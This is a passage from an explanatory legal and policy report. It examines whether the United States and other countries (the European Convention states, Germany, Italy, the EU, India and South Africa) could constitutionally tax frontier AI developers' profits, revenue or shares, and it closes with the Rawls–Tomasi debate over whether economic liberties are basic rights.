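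*Pollock* did not restrict taxes on business, and in 1909 Congress taxed corporations 1% of their net income above $5,000. Congress called this an excise, a kind of indirect tax, and the Court agreed in *Flint v. Stone Tracy Co.* (1911). It reasoned that Congress was taxing the privilege of doing business as a corporation and using income only to measure the amount. The measure could even include interest on city bonds, which Congress could not then tax directly. A corporation that did no business would owe nothing, whereas a property tax is due on ownership itself. The Court gave weight to Congress's choice of the word "excise", but it said that Congress could not change the nature of a tax by giving it a different name.

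The Sixteenth Amendment, ratified in 1913, let Congress tax "incomes, from whatever source derived, without apportionment". It reversed *Pollock* on income from property, but Congress must still apportion taxes on property itself.

### Gains without a sale

A founder who received shares in the model company when they were worth $1 has gained $999 a share on paper. Lawyers call such a gain unrealized until the owner turns it into something separate, usually by selling. If an unrealized gain is income, Congress can tax the founder now without apportioning the tax. If it is only a rise in the value of property, Congress has to wait for a sale or apportion the tax.

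The main precedent for waiting is *Eisner v. Macomber* (1920). In 1916 Standard Oil of California gave its shareholders one new share for every two they held. Myrtle Macomber, who had 2,200 shares, received 1,100 more, and the government taxed her on $19,877 of supposed income. She challenged the tax and won. She owned about 0.44% of the company both before and after receiving the new shares, so she was no richer.

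That would have been enough to decide the case, but the Court also defined income from property as a gain that is separated from the investment and received by the owner. "A growth or increment of value in the investment" did not qualify, and Congress could not make it income by defining it that way in a statute.

Later decisions narrowed *Macomber* without overruling it, and many people hoped that *Moore v. United States* (2024) would settle whether its definition of income still binds Congress. Charles and Kathleen Moore had invested $40,000 in a friend's Indian company for 13% of its shares. The company made good profits but paid none of them out. Under the 2017 tax on profits kept abroad, the Moores owed $14,729 on their share of the company's profits, and they argued that they had received no income to tax.

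They lost on narrow grounds. The company had realized income, and the Court held that Congress may treat a company's undistributed income as its shareholders' income and tax them on it, provided it has not already taxed the company. The majority expressly left open whether Congress may tax both the company and its shareholders on the same undistributed income. It also declined to rule on taxes on wealth and unrealized gains.

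In separate opinions, Justices Barrett, Alito, Thomas and Gorsuch concluded that Congress can tax income without apportionment only once somebody has realized it. A challenger to a tax on unrealized gains who kept those four votes would need only one more. Justice Jackson thought there was no realization requirement, and the other four justices did not commit themselves. *Moore and the Limits of the Taxing Power* (2024), an article in the Cato Supreme Court Review, concludes that the limits "remain unclear". In *Supreme Court Declines to Decide Whether Sixteenth Amendment Requires "Realization" to Tax Income* (2024), the Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could avoid the problem by basing future taxes on realized gains.

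### A tax on AI profits

A tax on AI companies' profits is the easiest to defend. The government would rely first on the Sixteenth Amendment, and then on *Flint* if a court doubted that the tax base was income. The company's apportionment argument would be very weak, so it would do better to lead with another objection, such as retroactivity.

A tax on revenue or tokens is nearly as safe from an apportionment challenge, even if the company is losing money. *Flint* relied on an earlier decision that upheld a tax on the gross receipts of sugar and oil refiners as an excise on their business.

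Congress would have difficulty if it also taxed shareholders on profits that the company had kept. Suppose the model company pays $42 billion in corporate tax in its $200 billion year and reinvests the other $158 billion. An investor with 10% of the shares has received nothing, but Congress treats $15.8 billion of the reinvested profit as that investor's income. The majority in *Moore* refused to endorse taxing both a company and its shareholders on the same undistributed profit. Congress could avoid the issue by taxing dividends when the company pays them, as it has done for more than a century.

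### A tax on the value of shares

If Congress charged shareholders 5% of the value of their AI stock, the investor with 10% of the model company would owe $5 billion, whether or not the shares had risen. Opponents would first cite *Pollock*, which described taxes on personal property as direct. They could add that the government's lawyers acknowledged in *Moore* that a wealth tax might count as a tax on property.

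The government would have to rely mainly on history. It could argue that the founders meant "direct" to cover only head taxes and taxes on land, and ask the Court to abandon the rest of *Pollock*. Justice Jackson was sympathetic to that reading in her *Moore* opinion, which no other justice joined. The Cato Institute, which opposes a federal wealth tax, correctly notes with regret that *Moore* "did not firmly close the door" on one, but an unapportioned tax on the full value of shares would probably still fail.

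Congress could improve its chances by taxing only the year's increase in value. If a share in the model company rose from $1,000 to $1,300, the tax would apply to the $300. The government could then argue that it was taxing income, and the court would have to decide whether income must be realized. The government cannot defend a tax on the whole value this way, because even owners who had lost money would owe it. Someone who bought a share for $1,200 that is now worth $1,000 would owe $50 under a 5% tax, despite having lost $200.

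Taxing the shares only when they change hands would be safer. Congress can tax the gain on a sale as income, and the Supreme Court upheld an inheritance tax in *Knowlton v. Moore* (1900) because it fell on the transfer of property at death. But a 35-year-old founder who borrows against the shares instead of selling them could put off both taxes for half a century.

### A stock tax called an excise

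A tax that the company pays by issuing shares is harder to classify. The government would first cite *Flint* and describe the tax as an excise on running a large AI business, measured and paid in stock. The Sanders bill fits this description fairly well, because a company owes nothing until its AI revenue passes a threshold. There is also some precedent for measuring an excise by stock, since from 1916 Congress charged corporations a small yearly excise on doing business, based on the value of their capital stock.

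Shareholders would reply that the label is wrong, and would first cite *Flint*'s distinction between owning property and doing business. A company with $250 million of AI revenue would owe half its stock, the same share as one with $25 billion, so the amount of business determines only whether the tax applies. The corporation tax in *Flint* was also annual, so a company could avoid future bills by closing down. A developer that had already passed the threshold could not avoid a one-time tax that way.

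*Macomber* would also help the shareholders, because under it courts must look at substance and disregard form. Standard Oil's new shares left each owner's fraction of the company unchanged, but the model company's new shares would halve it. Shareholders could argue that this is a tax on owning the company, regardless of who issues the shares.

The government probably has the stronger argument here. Courts have long read "excise" broadly, and in *Flint* the Court allowed Congress to measure the tax by something it could not have taxed directly. But no court has considered an excise that leaves the government owning half the taxpayer. Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect a challenge and respond in a footnote that the scope of apportionment is "far from certain". They are right, but that uncertainty should worry a drafter as much as it reassures one.

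The shareholders' two main arguments also conflict, because winning under the Takings Clause requires showing that the stock tax is not really a tax, while winning on apportionment requires showing that it is a direct tax. Lawyers can plead both in the same case. Investors who want to keep their votes would rather win on apportionment, because the Treasury would get no shares if the tax were void.

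The cash tax of 5% of market value that a company may choose to pay in stock needs the same defence. Congress should charge the company for carrying on an AI business, not shareholders for what they hold. Making the tax annual and letting it rise with the company's AI revenue would be safer still, although the tax would then look much more like an ordinary revenue tax.

### What a state can do

The apportionment rule does not restrict the states. According to *Pollock*, it was partly meant to protect them, since they had given up many sources of revenue to the federal government and direct taxes were the main one they had left. States and local governments tax the value of homes every year without apportionment. A state could tax AI shares in the same way, subject to its own constitution and other federal limits, including the Takings Clause. It could tax only people, property and business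 with some connection to the state.

California came close to trying this in 2026, but voters rejected the Billionaire Tax Act, which appeared on the November ballot as Proposition 40. The act would have imposed a one-time tax of 5% on the net worth of residents with more than $1 billion. It covered most of their wealth, including their ownership of companies (Kaplow, 2026, *California voters defeat billionaire tax proposal that divided Democrats*). A Californian with 10% of the model company would have owed $5 billion on those shares, while an investor in Texas with the same holding would have owed nothing. The $5 billion would have been payable at $1 billion a year for five years, plus a small charge for the delay.

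The healthcare workers' union behind the measure expected it to raise $100 billion. Critics, including the lawyer Alex Spiro and the law firm Baker Botts, argued that key parts were unconstitutional and that the money might never arrive. Defenders replied in a memo, *Correcting the Record* (2026), that these were mostly old arguments that courts had rejected repeatedly, in some cases for more than a hundred years.

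The defenders had a good answer to one likely objection, that California was taxing shares in companies based elsewhere. In *Kirtland v. Hotchkiss* (1879), the Supreme Court let Connecticut tax a resident on loans secured by land in Chicago. The act was more vulnerable to a challenge over its timing. It applied to people who lived in California on 1 January 2026, ten months before the vote, so a billionaire who moved to Texas that February would still have owed the full amount. Courts have been warier of retroactivity when the tax is entirely new.

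Voters rejected the tax by 52.8% to 47.2%, according to *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California's wealth tax. It worked* (Hwang, 2026), so no court now has any reason to decide whether the tax was valid. Governor Gavin Newsom had opposed it, and the union had offered in June to cut the rate to 2% but reached no deal.

Voters also narrowly approved Proposition 42, which bans future state taxes on people's financial assets. ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026) reports that only another ballot measure, not lawmakers, can undo the ban. The union plans to try again in 2028, but it will have to persuade voters both to lift the ban and to pass the tax. The federal Constitution allows states to tax ownership of AI shares, but California, the home state of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, has given up that power for now. It can still tax income from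 the shares, and in the same election its voters indefinitely extended a higher tax on incomes above $371,000.

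## Testing a scheme outside the United States

Only the United States has the apportionment rule. Norway, Spain and Switzerland tax their residents' wealth every year, including shares, without dividing the tax by population. Most countries protect property, but they differ in how they word the protection and how they rank it against other rights. The German constitution allows the state to acquire a company for less than its market price, which the American one normally does not. But Italian judges struck down an energy tax that American judges would almost certainly have upheld.

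| Provision | Wording on taxes | Payment for property the state acquires |
|---|---|---|
| US Fifth Amendment | None | "Just compensation", normally market value |
| European Convention, Protocol 1, Article 1 | Preserves the state's right to collect taxes | No wording; judges normally require a sum reasonably related to value |
| German Basic Law, Articles 14 and 15 | None | A fair balance between public and private interests |
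| Indian Constitution, Article 300A | None | No wording; judges have inferred a duty to pay |
| South African Constitution, section 25 | None | "Just and equitable", with market value as one factor |

### The European Convention

The European Convention on Human Rights has 46 member states, including the United Kingdom and every EU country, and nearly all of them have ratified its first protocol. Article 1 of the protocol entitles "every natural or legal person" to the peaceful enjoyment of possessions, so a company can complain in its own name. The state may deprive someone of possessions only in the public interest and under conditions laid down by law. The article's final sentence preserves the state's right to pass laws "to secure the payment of taxes or other contributions or penalties".

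The European Court of Human Rights still reviews taxes under this wording, and it treats every tax as an interference with property. It asks whether the tax has a proper legal basis, serves a public purpose and strikes a "fair balance" between the interests of the community and the taxpayer. A tax fails if it places an unreasonable burden on the taxpayer or fundamentally undermines their finances. The court gives governments wide discretion, and they usually win.

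The European Court of Human Rights ruled against Hungary in *N.K.M. v. Hungary* (2013). The applicant had been a civil servant for thirty years when her ministry dismissed her in 2011, during a wave of lay-offs. The law entitled her to eight months' salary as severance pay, but a new tax took 98% of everything above 3.5 million forints. Her employer withheld the tax before she received the money. The tax took about 52% of her total severance, when the general income tax rate was 16%.

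Hungary's Constitutional Court had struck down the first version of this tax in October 2010. A replacement bill reached parliament the same day, and parliament also restricted the court's power to review tax laws. The final version came into force only about ten weeks before the applicant's job ended.

All seven Strasbourg judges found a violation of her right to property. They said the rate "cannot be decisive in itself" and weighed it with other facts. She had acted in good faith, she was unemployed when she was taxed, and severance pay is meant to help people find new work. The tax also singled out a small group and gave them no time to prepare. Three of the judges said they had voted with some hesitation and did not think the judgment changed the usual rule, under which a tax stands unless it is arbitrary or has no reasonable foundation.

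A frontier AI developer could make only part of this argument. If a European state suddenly taxed 98% of one developer's profits, the company could complain that the state had singled it out and given it no warning. But it could not claim the hardship of a person without a job, and its profits do not serve a recognised social purpose as severance pay does. If the rate were 60% and the state gave a few years' notice, the company would very probably lose.

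A tax paid in shares might fare differently in Europe than in the United States. American courts would first have to decide whether it was a tax or a taking, and the outcome would depend almost entirely on that decision. In *N.K.M.*, the European Court of Human Rights declined to treat that kind of classification as decisive for a redistributive measure, because the court requires a legitimate aim and a fair balance in either case.

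The court has also dealt with dilution. In *Sovtransavto v. Ukraine* (2002), a Russian haulage company's stake in a Ukrainian one fell from 49% to about 21% after the Ukrainian company repeatedly increased its capital. The court accepted that the stake was a possession and found a violation, mainly because the Ukrainian courts had handled the Russian company's challenge unfairly. So a government that diluted existing shareholders could not escape review by arguing that they still held the same number of shares.

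If the state acquires property outright, the Convention normally requires it to pay compensation, which may be below market value. In *James v. United Kingdom* (1986), the court allowed a law under which long-term tenants could buy their houses from the Duke of Westminster's trustees on favourable terms. It reasoned that economic reform or greater social justice may justify paying less than full market value. In *Lithgow v. United Kingdom* (1986), it accepted the formula Britain had used to value aircraft and shipbuilding companies when it nationalised them, although the former owners said they had received a fraction of what the companies were worth.

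Suppose the model company were European and its government bought a tenth of the shares, worth $100 billion, for $70 billion. The owners could claim the other $30 billion in the United States but might not get it in Europe, in which case the purchase would redistribute that amount to the public. A government that took half the shares for nothing would have a much weaker case, since the court accepts no compensation only in exceptional circumstances. The government could still argue that it was collecting a tax. That argument would probably fail for a one-off demand of 50% from a handful of companies, but the court has never had such a case.

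### Germany

Article 14 of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, guarantees property and leaves its content and limits to ordinary legislation. It also states that property "entails obligations" and that its use should serve the public good as well. This makes laws that restrict owners easier to defend. In 1979, for instance, the Federal Constitutional Court upheld a law giving employees nearly equal representation on the supervisory boards of large companies, partly because of those companies' social role. The court distinguished shares from more personal kinds of property, because a shareholder in a large company controls it only through its institutions and depends on other people's work. Shares in a frontier AI developer would be a fairly clear example of this less personal kind of property.

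Article 14 also limits taxes, but it sets no general ceiling of 50%. In a 1995 decision about the wealth tax, the Constitutional Court said that the total tax on the yield from property should stay close to half of that yield. It drew this from the word *zugleich* ("at the same time") in Article 14, which suggested that owners and the public should benefit about equally. A married couple whose income tax and local business tax together exceeded half of their income tried to extend the principle to income, but the court ruled against them in 2006. It accepted that Article 14 protected their income, but required only that a tax be proportionate and leave even people with high incomes a substantial benefit from what they earn.

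In *N.K.M.*, the European Court of Human Rights mentioned Germany as a country where tax rates above 50% had recently been found unconstitutional. Given the 2006 decision, that is misleading at best. A German tax that took 46% of the model company's $200 billion profit would not come close to infringing Article 14, and one that took 60% would probably not infringe it either.

Germany has also taxed wealth itself. A 1952 law imposed a 50% levy on the assets people still had after the war, to help refugees and others who had lost everything. Owners could pay in instalments over about thirty years, so most paid out of income and didn't have to sell. The Basic Law still lists one-time levies on property among the federal government's sources of revenue. A 50% levy on the model company's value, spread over thirty years, would come to about $17 billion a year before interest. But many German lawyers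 think such a levy requires an exceptional financial emergency, and large AI profits would not be one.

Article 15 goes further, allowing the state to transfer land, natural resources and "means of production" into public ownership. Parliament must fix the compensation by law and balance the interests of the public against those of the owners. No German government has used this power. In 2021 a majority of Berlin's voters supported using it against large housing companies. In 2023 most members of an expert commission concluded that the city could lawfully do this and pay less than market value.

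Whether an AI developer counts as a means of production is arguable, because some lawyers limit the term to plants that make goods, while others include any business that produces goods or services. The purpose of the transfer is a bigger obstacle. Article 15 requires a form of enterprise that serves the community, which lawyers generally take to mean one that is not run for profit. A public fund that wanted the model company to keep making $200 billion a year, so that the fund could pay dividends to citizens, would fit this requirement badly. Article 15 is better suited to a government that wants to change what an AI company does.

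### Italy's energy taxes

In 2008 Italy added 5.5 percentage points to the corporate tax rate of energy companies with revenue above €25 million, and told them not to pass the cost on to consumers. Oil prices had soared during an economic crisis, and the government wanted a share of the extra profits. The press called the measure the "Robin Hood tax". Scat Punti Vendita, which sold petrol, paid the tax and sought a refund. The Italian Constitutional Court's *Judgment No. 10 Year 2015* (2015) declared the tax unconstitutional.

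The court decided the case on equality, and property played no part. Article 53 of Italy's constitution requires people to contribute according to their ability to pay, and the court reads it together with the general guarantee of equality in Article 3. Parliament may tax one industry differently if it has a good reason and the design of the tax matches that reason. The court accepted the reason in this case because the oil industry could plausibly earn unusually high profits from its position. There were few companies, new competitors found it hard to enter, and drivers had to buy fuel even when it was expensive.

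The surcharge's design did not match its purpose. It applied to a company's entire income, including what the company would have earned without the price rise. It had no end date, although it was justified as a response to a temporary crisis. The ban on passing the cost on to consumers was almost impossible to enforce, so the people the surcharge was supposed to help might end up paying it.

An Italian tax on AI profits could have the same faults. Suppose Italy charged its own version of the model company a permanent extra 5.5% on all its profit. In the good year, the company would pay $11 billion more on its $200 billion profit. Parliament would have to justify the higher rate on all of that profit, even though some of it would be an ordinary return on investment. An "excess profits" tax like the one in Senator Kelly's bill would be easier to defend in Italy than a flat surcharge on AI companies,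 because it would apply only to the profit that the government regarded as exceptional. In the United States, the choice between the two taxes hardly matters constitutionally.

The Italian Constitutional Court made its ruling in favor of the oil companies effective only from the day after publication, so not every company could recover what it had paid. The court thought that refunds would unbalance the state's budget and redistribute wealth to companies that had done well during the crisis. In the United States, by contrast, taxpayers can normally recover an unapportioned direct tax that they have paid.

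Italy tried again in 2022 with a one-off contribution from energy companies. It used VAT returns to compare each company's sales minus purchases with the same period a year earlier, and charged companies whose balance had risen by more than 10% and more than €5 million. The measure of profit was crude, because a company that had only sold more fuel could owe the tax. The Italian Constitutional Court said the measure would normally have failed, but accepted it because the government had to act quickly and had no better data. The court's *Excise duties must not be included in the taxable base* (2024) reports that the levy failed only in counting excise duties as part of the companies' gains, although the companies passed that money on to the state.

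This time the companies also complained about property, under both the Italian constitution and the European Convention, and lost on both grounds. The court held that a tax creates a duty to pay the state and is not an expropriation, so the right test is ability to pay. In a later ruling it also upheld a rule barring companies from deducting the contribution from their corporate tax, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Energy companies, the Consulta 'saves' the tax on extra-profits* (2025).

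### Who may impose a European levy

The EU introduced its own levy on fossil fuel companies in October 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine drove up energy prices. It applied to profits in 2022 and 2023 that were more than 20% above a company's average for the preceding four years. The minimum rate was 33%, and member states could use an equivalent national tax instead.

That formula was designed to find windfalls in a mature industry, and it would produce odd results for AI because it would treat all of a young company's first profits as a windfall. Suppose two companies each make $200 billion. One is long established and has averaged $150 billion a year, so its first $180 billion is exempt and it owes 33% of the remaining $20 billion, or $6.6 billion. The other is the model company, which made losses in each of the previous four years. The EU's regulation treated a negative average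 as zero, so the whole $200 billion would count as surplus and the company would owe $66 billion.

Energy companies in Belgium, Ireland and Italy challenged the levy, and the Court of Justice of the European Union heard their cases together on 9 June 2026, according to its *Hearings*. The Irish court had asked about the right to property and the freedom to run a business, among other things, but the main dispute was whether the EU had the power to adopt the levy as it did. EU tax laws normally need the agreement of all 27 governments, but ministers adopted the levy by qualified majority under Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a provision for economic emergencies.

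In October 2026 Athanasios Rantos, one of the advocates general who advise the EU's judges, recommended upholding the levy. He considered it urgent, temporary and proportionate, and thought it did not need unanimity because it did not harmonise national taxes (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Advocate General Rantos*, 2026). But he thought member states were not generally free to change which kinds of company had to pay. Italy may have done so with its 2023 levy, which also covered companies further down the supply chain. The Italian Constitutional Court (2025) had paused a case about that levy to ask the EU's judges about this.

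The judges often follow an advocate general's opinion but don't have to, and they had not yet ruled when taz reported the opinion in *Klage von Energiekonzernen* (2026). Other energy companies have asked the EU's General Court to annul parts of the regulation. *The Uncertainty Regarding the Price Cap Levy of Regulation 2022/1854* (Vovk 2026) reports that the companies in one of those cases argue that the regulation was really a tax and so needed unanimity.

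The same regulation capped what many electricity producers could earn. A wind farm that sold power at €300 per megawatt-hour could keep €180 and had to hand over €120. This was in effect a 100% tax on revenue above the cap. Two rulings, in December 2025 and January 2026, concerned how member states had applied the cap. Vovk reports that states may estimate a producer's revenue if the estimate reflects the real market, and may set stricter caps. If judges took the same approach to AI, a tax on tokens could use estimated prices, but a government could not use a list price nobody paid to value tokens that a company gave away.

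In spring 2026, the finance ministers of Italy, Germany, Spain, Portugal and Austria asked the European Commission for a similar tax with "a solid legal foundation", according to LaPresse (2026). A legal study found that the EU could again bypass national vetoes, according to Euronews' *EU windfall tax on fossil fuel profits legally feasible, study finds* (2026).

This would be harder to do for AI. Rantos relied on the exceptional and temporary nature of the energy levy, while a scheme to share AI profits would be meant to last. If AI caused sudden mass unemployment, the EU could argue that it faced an economic emergency, but that might justify a levy for a year or two at most. A permanent EU tax would almost certainly need unanimity, and Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters, would have a reason to object. Member states could still act alone.

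### India and South Africa

India's 1950 constitution made property a fundamental right. Over the next three decades, Parliament repeatedly amended the constitution so that it could redistribute land and nationalise industries. In 1978 it removed property from the fundamental rights and added Article 300A, under which the state may deprive people of property only by authority of law. Owners can no longer take a property claim directly to the Supreme Court as a violation of a fundamental right, and must normally start in a state's High Court.

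The demotion mattered less than it might seem, because judges now call property a constitutional and human right and have inferred from Article 300A that the state should normally pay for what it acquires. Still, the text does not require payment at market value, and a legislature has more room than in the United States to pay less.

Another provision, Article 39(b), tells the state to distribute the "material resources of the community" for the common good. No one can sue to enforce it, but Article 31C shields laws that genuinely pursue this aim from challenge under the guarantees of equality and of freedoms such as carrying on a business. It therefore matters whether a private company's assets can be resources of the community.

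In *Property Owners Association & Ors. v. State of Maharashtra & Ors* (2024), nine judges of the Supreme Court of India considered whether private property counts as a community resource. Landlords in Mumbai had challenged a law that let the state acquire dilapidated buildings for their tenants at a price of a hundred months' rent. An influential opinion from the 1970s had treated practically all private property as a community resource, including cars. Chief Justice Chandrachud, writing for seven judges, rejected that view as an attempt to write one economic theory into the constitution. The majority held that some private property could qualify, depending on its nature, its effect on the community's well-being, its scarcity, and the consequences of leaving it concentrated in private hands. The examples included forests, minerals and the radio spectrum.

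Justice Dhulia dissented and would have left the choice to the legislature. Justice Nagarathna took a middle position, writing that almost anything except personal belongings could become a community resource, but only once the state had lawfully acquired it or its owner had given it away. Supreme Court Observer's *Nature of private property* counts the vote against the widest reading as eight to one.

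Frontier AI is a strong candidate on concentration, since a few companies build the best models. Scarcity is harder to establish. Advanced chips and electricity are scarce, but anyone who has a model's weights can copy them at almost no cost. An Indian government would have a better argument for treating data centres as a community resource than for treating an AI company's shares as one.

Even if the state succeeded in classifying AI companies as a community resource, it would need a separate power to acquire them, because the Supreme Court of India held that Article 39(b) gives it none. That power comes from elsewhere, including eminent domain, and Article 300A continues to apply. The classification would help to defeat the complaint that a law had unfairly singled out AI companies, but it would not settle what the state had to pay them. *A Discussion on Property Owners Association v. State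 of Maharashtra*, an essay on the blog Law and Other Things, criticises the judgment for not engaging with eminent domain, which is what a dispute over an AI company would probably end up being about.

Section 25 of South Africa's bill of rights protects property but also provides for redistribution. It forbids arbitrary deprivation and requires "just and equitable" compensation for expropriation. Market value is one factor in that compensation, alongside the history of the property, the purpose of the expropriation and how much the state has invested in the property. State investment could lower the compensation owed for an AI company that had grown with public grants or cheap public electricity.

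Tax collection can also violate section 25. In a 2002 case, the revenue service seized cars that a bank had leased to companies with unpaid customs debts. The Constitutional Court held that the seizure was arbitrary, because the bank owned the cars and had nothing to do with the debts.

### What another state can tax

All this helps a government only if it has something to tax. Most frontier AI developers are American, although Google DeepMind is based in London, Mistral is French, and China has several strong companies.

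Under most tax treaties, a country may tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a fixed place of business there, such as an office, and may tax only the profits attributable to that place. A developer can sell access to its models to customers in France from servers in Virginia. If it has a small French office that does only marketing, France can tax only the profit from marketing. Companies can also reduce their taxable profits in a country by moving them elsewhere on paper. A French tax of 50% on AI profits might therefore collect very little, even if it were constitutional.

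Several governments have therefore taxed revenue instead. In 2019 France introduced a 3% tax on what large companies earn from online advertising and marketplaces, and the United Kingdom followed with a 2% tax. These taxes mostly don't cover subscriptions to AI models, but a legislature could extend them to do so. If the model company earned $2 billion of this year's $40 billion in revenue from French customers, a 3% tax would raise $60 million, even though the company is losing money. The main risk is diplomatic. Canada abandoned its digital services tax in June 2025, a day before the first payments were due, after President Trump broke off trade talks over it.

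Value-added tax (VAT) reaches foreign sellers more easily. About 170 countries have one, and Sean Bray of the Tax Foundation told Bloomberg Government that extending these taxes to more digital services would be better than inventing an AI tax. His suggestion is practical, but customers usually pay most of a VAT, so it does little to redistribute a developer's profits.

A stock tax has the least reach over foreign companies. Britain could order a British company to issue shares to a public fund, but American law governs the issue of shares in an American corporation. Britain could demand shares in an American AI company's London subsidiary, which might hold some office leases and employ some engineers while the parent kept the models. It could also make the transfer of parent shares a condition of doing business in Britain. The company would then have to decide whether access to the British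 market was worth giving up the shares.

Buying shares at market value has no such limits. Norway's sovereign wealth fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares without taxing any foreign company. A 1.5% stake in the model company would cost $15 billion. If the company paid out everything left after American corporate tax in the year it made $200 billion in profit, Norway would receive about $2.4 billion, before any American tax on the dividend.

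### Investment treaties

A foreign shareholder may have a remedy that local shareholders lack. More than two thousand investment treaties are in force, and most let an investor from one country sue the other country before international arbitrators. The treaties usually count shares as investments. They require a state that expropriates an investment to pay its market value, even if the state's own constitution allows less. They also promise "fair and equitable treatment", a vague standard that can cover sudden and drastic changes in the law.

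Many treaties limit claims about taxes, and the wording can decide a case. In 2006 Ecuador began collecting half of foreign oil companies' revenue above a reference price, and it raised the rate to 99% the next year. Burlington, an American company, sued under a treaty that barred most complaints about taxes but allowed claims of expropriation. The arbitrators held that even the 99% rate was not an expropriation, because the business kept much of its value. Ecuador did have to compensate Burlington for later taking over the oil fields. Perenco sued under a French treaty without the same exclusion, and a different panel found the 99% rate unfair but not the 50% rate. European windfall taxes have led to similar claims. In 2023 the refinery owner Klesch began arbitration against the EU, Germany and Denmark over the solidarity contribution.

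American investors have this protection in only some countries. The United States has investment treaties with Poland, Romania and several other countries in central and eastern Europe, but it has none that allows ordinary arbitration claims against Germany, France, Britain, India or South Africa. Investors can sometimes get around this by holding their shares through a company in a country with a better treaty, but they have to do so early. Philip Morris moved its Australian business under a Hong Kong company after Australia had announced plain packaging for cigarettes, and arbitrators dismissed its claim in 2015 as an abuse of rights.

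Foreign investors can also use the treaties against the United States. Its free trade agreement with Singapore allows investors to bring arbitration claims, and GIC, a Singaporean state fund, has invested in Anthropic. Under a stock tax like the one in the Sanders bill, GIC could ask arbitrators to treat the loss of half its stake as an expropriation, even if American courts had decided that American shareholders were owed nothing. GIC would first have to submit the issue to the tax authorities of both countries, who could block the claim by agreeing that the tax was not an expropriation.

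## Deciding whether economic liberties are basic rights

Philosophers disagree more about whether a constitution should protect property than about whether it should protect speech, religion or the vote. Almost all liberals think a state may not ban a religion to make people richer. Whether it may restrict ownership or trade for that reason depends on whether economic liberties are also basic rights.

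Economic liberties are the freedoms people have as workers, traders, owners and consumers. A basic right is one that a government may limit only to secure basic rights for everyone. As von Platz points out in *Are economic liberties basic rights?* (2013), the more economic liberties count as basic rights, the fewer economic questions voters can decide. People who disagree about income tax, inheritance tax or the minimum wage often disagree partly about which economic liberties are basic.

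### Rawls's two principles

The American philosopher John Rawls set the terms of the modern debate in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls asked which rules people would choose for their society if they did not know their own class, talents, religion or aims in life. He called this imagined situation the original position. People in it have a reason to protect every religion, since they might belong to any of them, and to care how the poor live, since they might be poor themselves.

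Rawls argued that they would choose two principles, which he restated with a small change in *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority* (1981). The first gives everyone an equal right to a "fully adequate scheme of equal basic liberties", so long as everyone else can have the same. The second allows social and economic inequalities on two conditions. The better positions must be open to all under fair equality of opportunity, and the inequalities must benefit the least advantaged as much as possible. This last condition is called the difference principle. It favours an economic system that leaves the poorest with $25,000 a year over one that leaves them with $20,000, even if the first makes the rich much richer.

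Rawls specifies the basic liberties by a list: freedom of thought and conscience, the political liberties, freedom of association, the liberty and integrity of the person, and the rights that make up the rule of law. The version in *A Theory of Justice*, which Taylor quotes in *The Priority of Liberty*, also includes the right to hold personal property. Liberty in general has no special status. For example, a speed limit makes drivers less free but restricts none of the liberties on the list.

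The first principle has priority over the second, so a state may limit a basic liberty only for the sake of other basic liberties. It may not, for example, take the vote away from a group that keeps blocking policies needed for economic growth, or conscript people in a discriminatory way to minimize the disruption of raising an army. The rule holds even if the people who lose the liberty would themselves gain the money.

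States may still regulate basic liberties. For example, a debate needs a chair to decide who speaks when, but the chair may not forbid an opinion. Rawls thought the law must leave the "central range of application" of each liberty intact, but that the state had more room to act outside it.

Because basic liberties have such strict priority, Rawls wanted a short list of them. Each addition creates new conflicts between basic liberties and may weaken the most important ones. A liberty not on the list still has some protection, since the state needs a sufficient reason to restrict any conduct, but that reason can be economic.

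### How a liberty gets onto the list

In 1973 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart complained that Rawls had not explained why people in the original position would choose these liberties in particular. Rawls answered by tying the list to two abilities that citizens need to cooperate as equals, which he called the moral powers. One is a sense of justice, the ability to propose fair terms of cooperation and keep to them. The other is the capacity for a conception of the good, the ability to form, revise and pursue a view of what makes life worth living. A liberty is basic if citizens need it to develop and use either power adequately.

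Von Platz finds three ways a liberty can pass this test. Political liberties and free speech pass because people need them to exercise a sense of justice. Liberty of conscience and freedom of association pass because people need them to work out how to live. Other liberties pass indirectly, because the first two groups would not be secure without them.

Personal property and choice of occupation belong to this indirect group. Patten (2014), in *Are the Economic Liberties Basic?*, quotes Rawls's reason for protecting personal property, which is to give people "a sufficient material basis for a sense of personal independence and self-respect". People whose government could take their clothes, books and letters at any time would hesitate to criticise it. Rawls wrote less about occupation, but Patten offers a plausible reason for protecting it, which is that most people spend a large part of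 their waking hours at work, so a state that assigned them to jobs would severely limit their efforts to lead their own lives.

Productive property means things like farmland, factories and company shares. A nurse might own the contents of a rented flat, have chosen nursing and be free to leave it. That nurse can vote, argue about politics, join a church or lose faith in it, and plan a different life without owning any part of the hospital. Rawls concluded that the moral powers do not require private ownership of productive assets. He also left the socialist counterpart, a right to share in controlling such assets collectively, out of the basic rights. Under his second principle, a society can decide both matters by which arrangement works fairly.

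The conclusion is plausible, but Rawls barely argued for it. Von Platz calls this a "troubling lacuna" because so much depends on which liberties the list leaves out. The nurse's case shows that some people can do without productive property, but others might not be able to.

### Tomasi's argument

John Tomasi tried to fill this gap in *Free Market Fairness* (2012) and reached the opposite conclusion. He accepts Rawls's picture of society as cooperation between free and equal citizens, along with the two principles and the priority of liberty. Libertarians usually start instead from natural rights to property, which Rawls's followers reject. Tomasi describes the moral powers as a capacity for "responsible self-authorship", by which he means directing one's own life and recognising that other people direct theirs. He then argues that Rawls's reasons for protecting a few economic liberties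 are equally good reasons for protecting many more.

Tomasi first argues that if choosing an occupation matters because it expresses a person's values, then choices about where to work, for how many hours and on what terms matter for the same reason. Two accountants may live very different lives because one works sixty hours a week for a bank and the other works twenty for a charity. If the state makes these decisions for them, they lose part of the authorship of their own lives.

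Tomasi extends the argument to property. Personal belongings give people security and independence and express who they are, but for many people a business does the same. His example is Amy, a college dropout who builds up good credit, gets a loan and opens a dog-washing shop. She takes pride in seeing her name on the sign every morning. It is hard to explain why her furniture should have the highest protection but her shop should not.

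Saving, spending and investing force people to decide what they care about most, for example whether to pay for a child's education or retire early. Tomasi concludes that Rawls was not justified in treating economic life as an exception.

| Liberties | Rawls | Tomasi |
|---|---|---|
| Working | Choice of occupation is basic | Setting many of the terms of work is basic too |
| Trading and running a business | Not basic | Basic |
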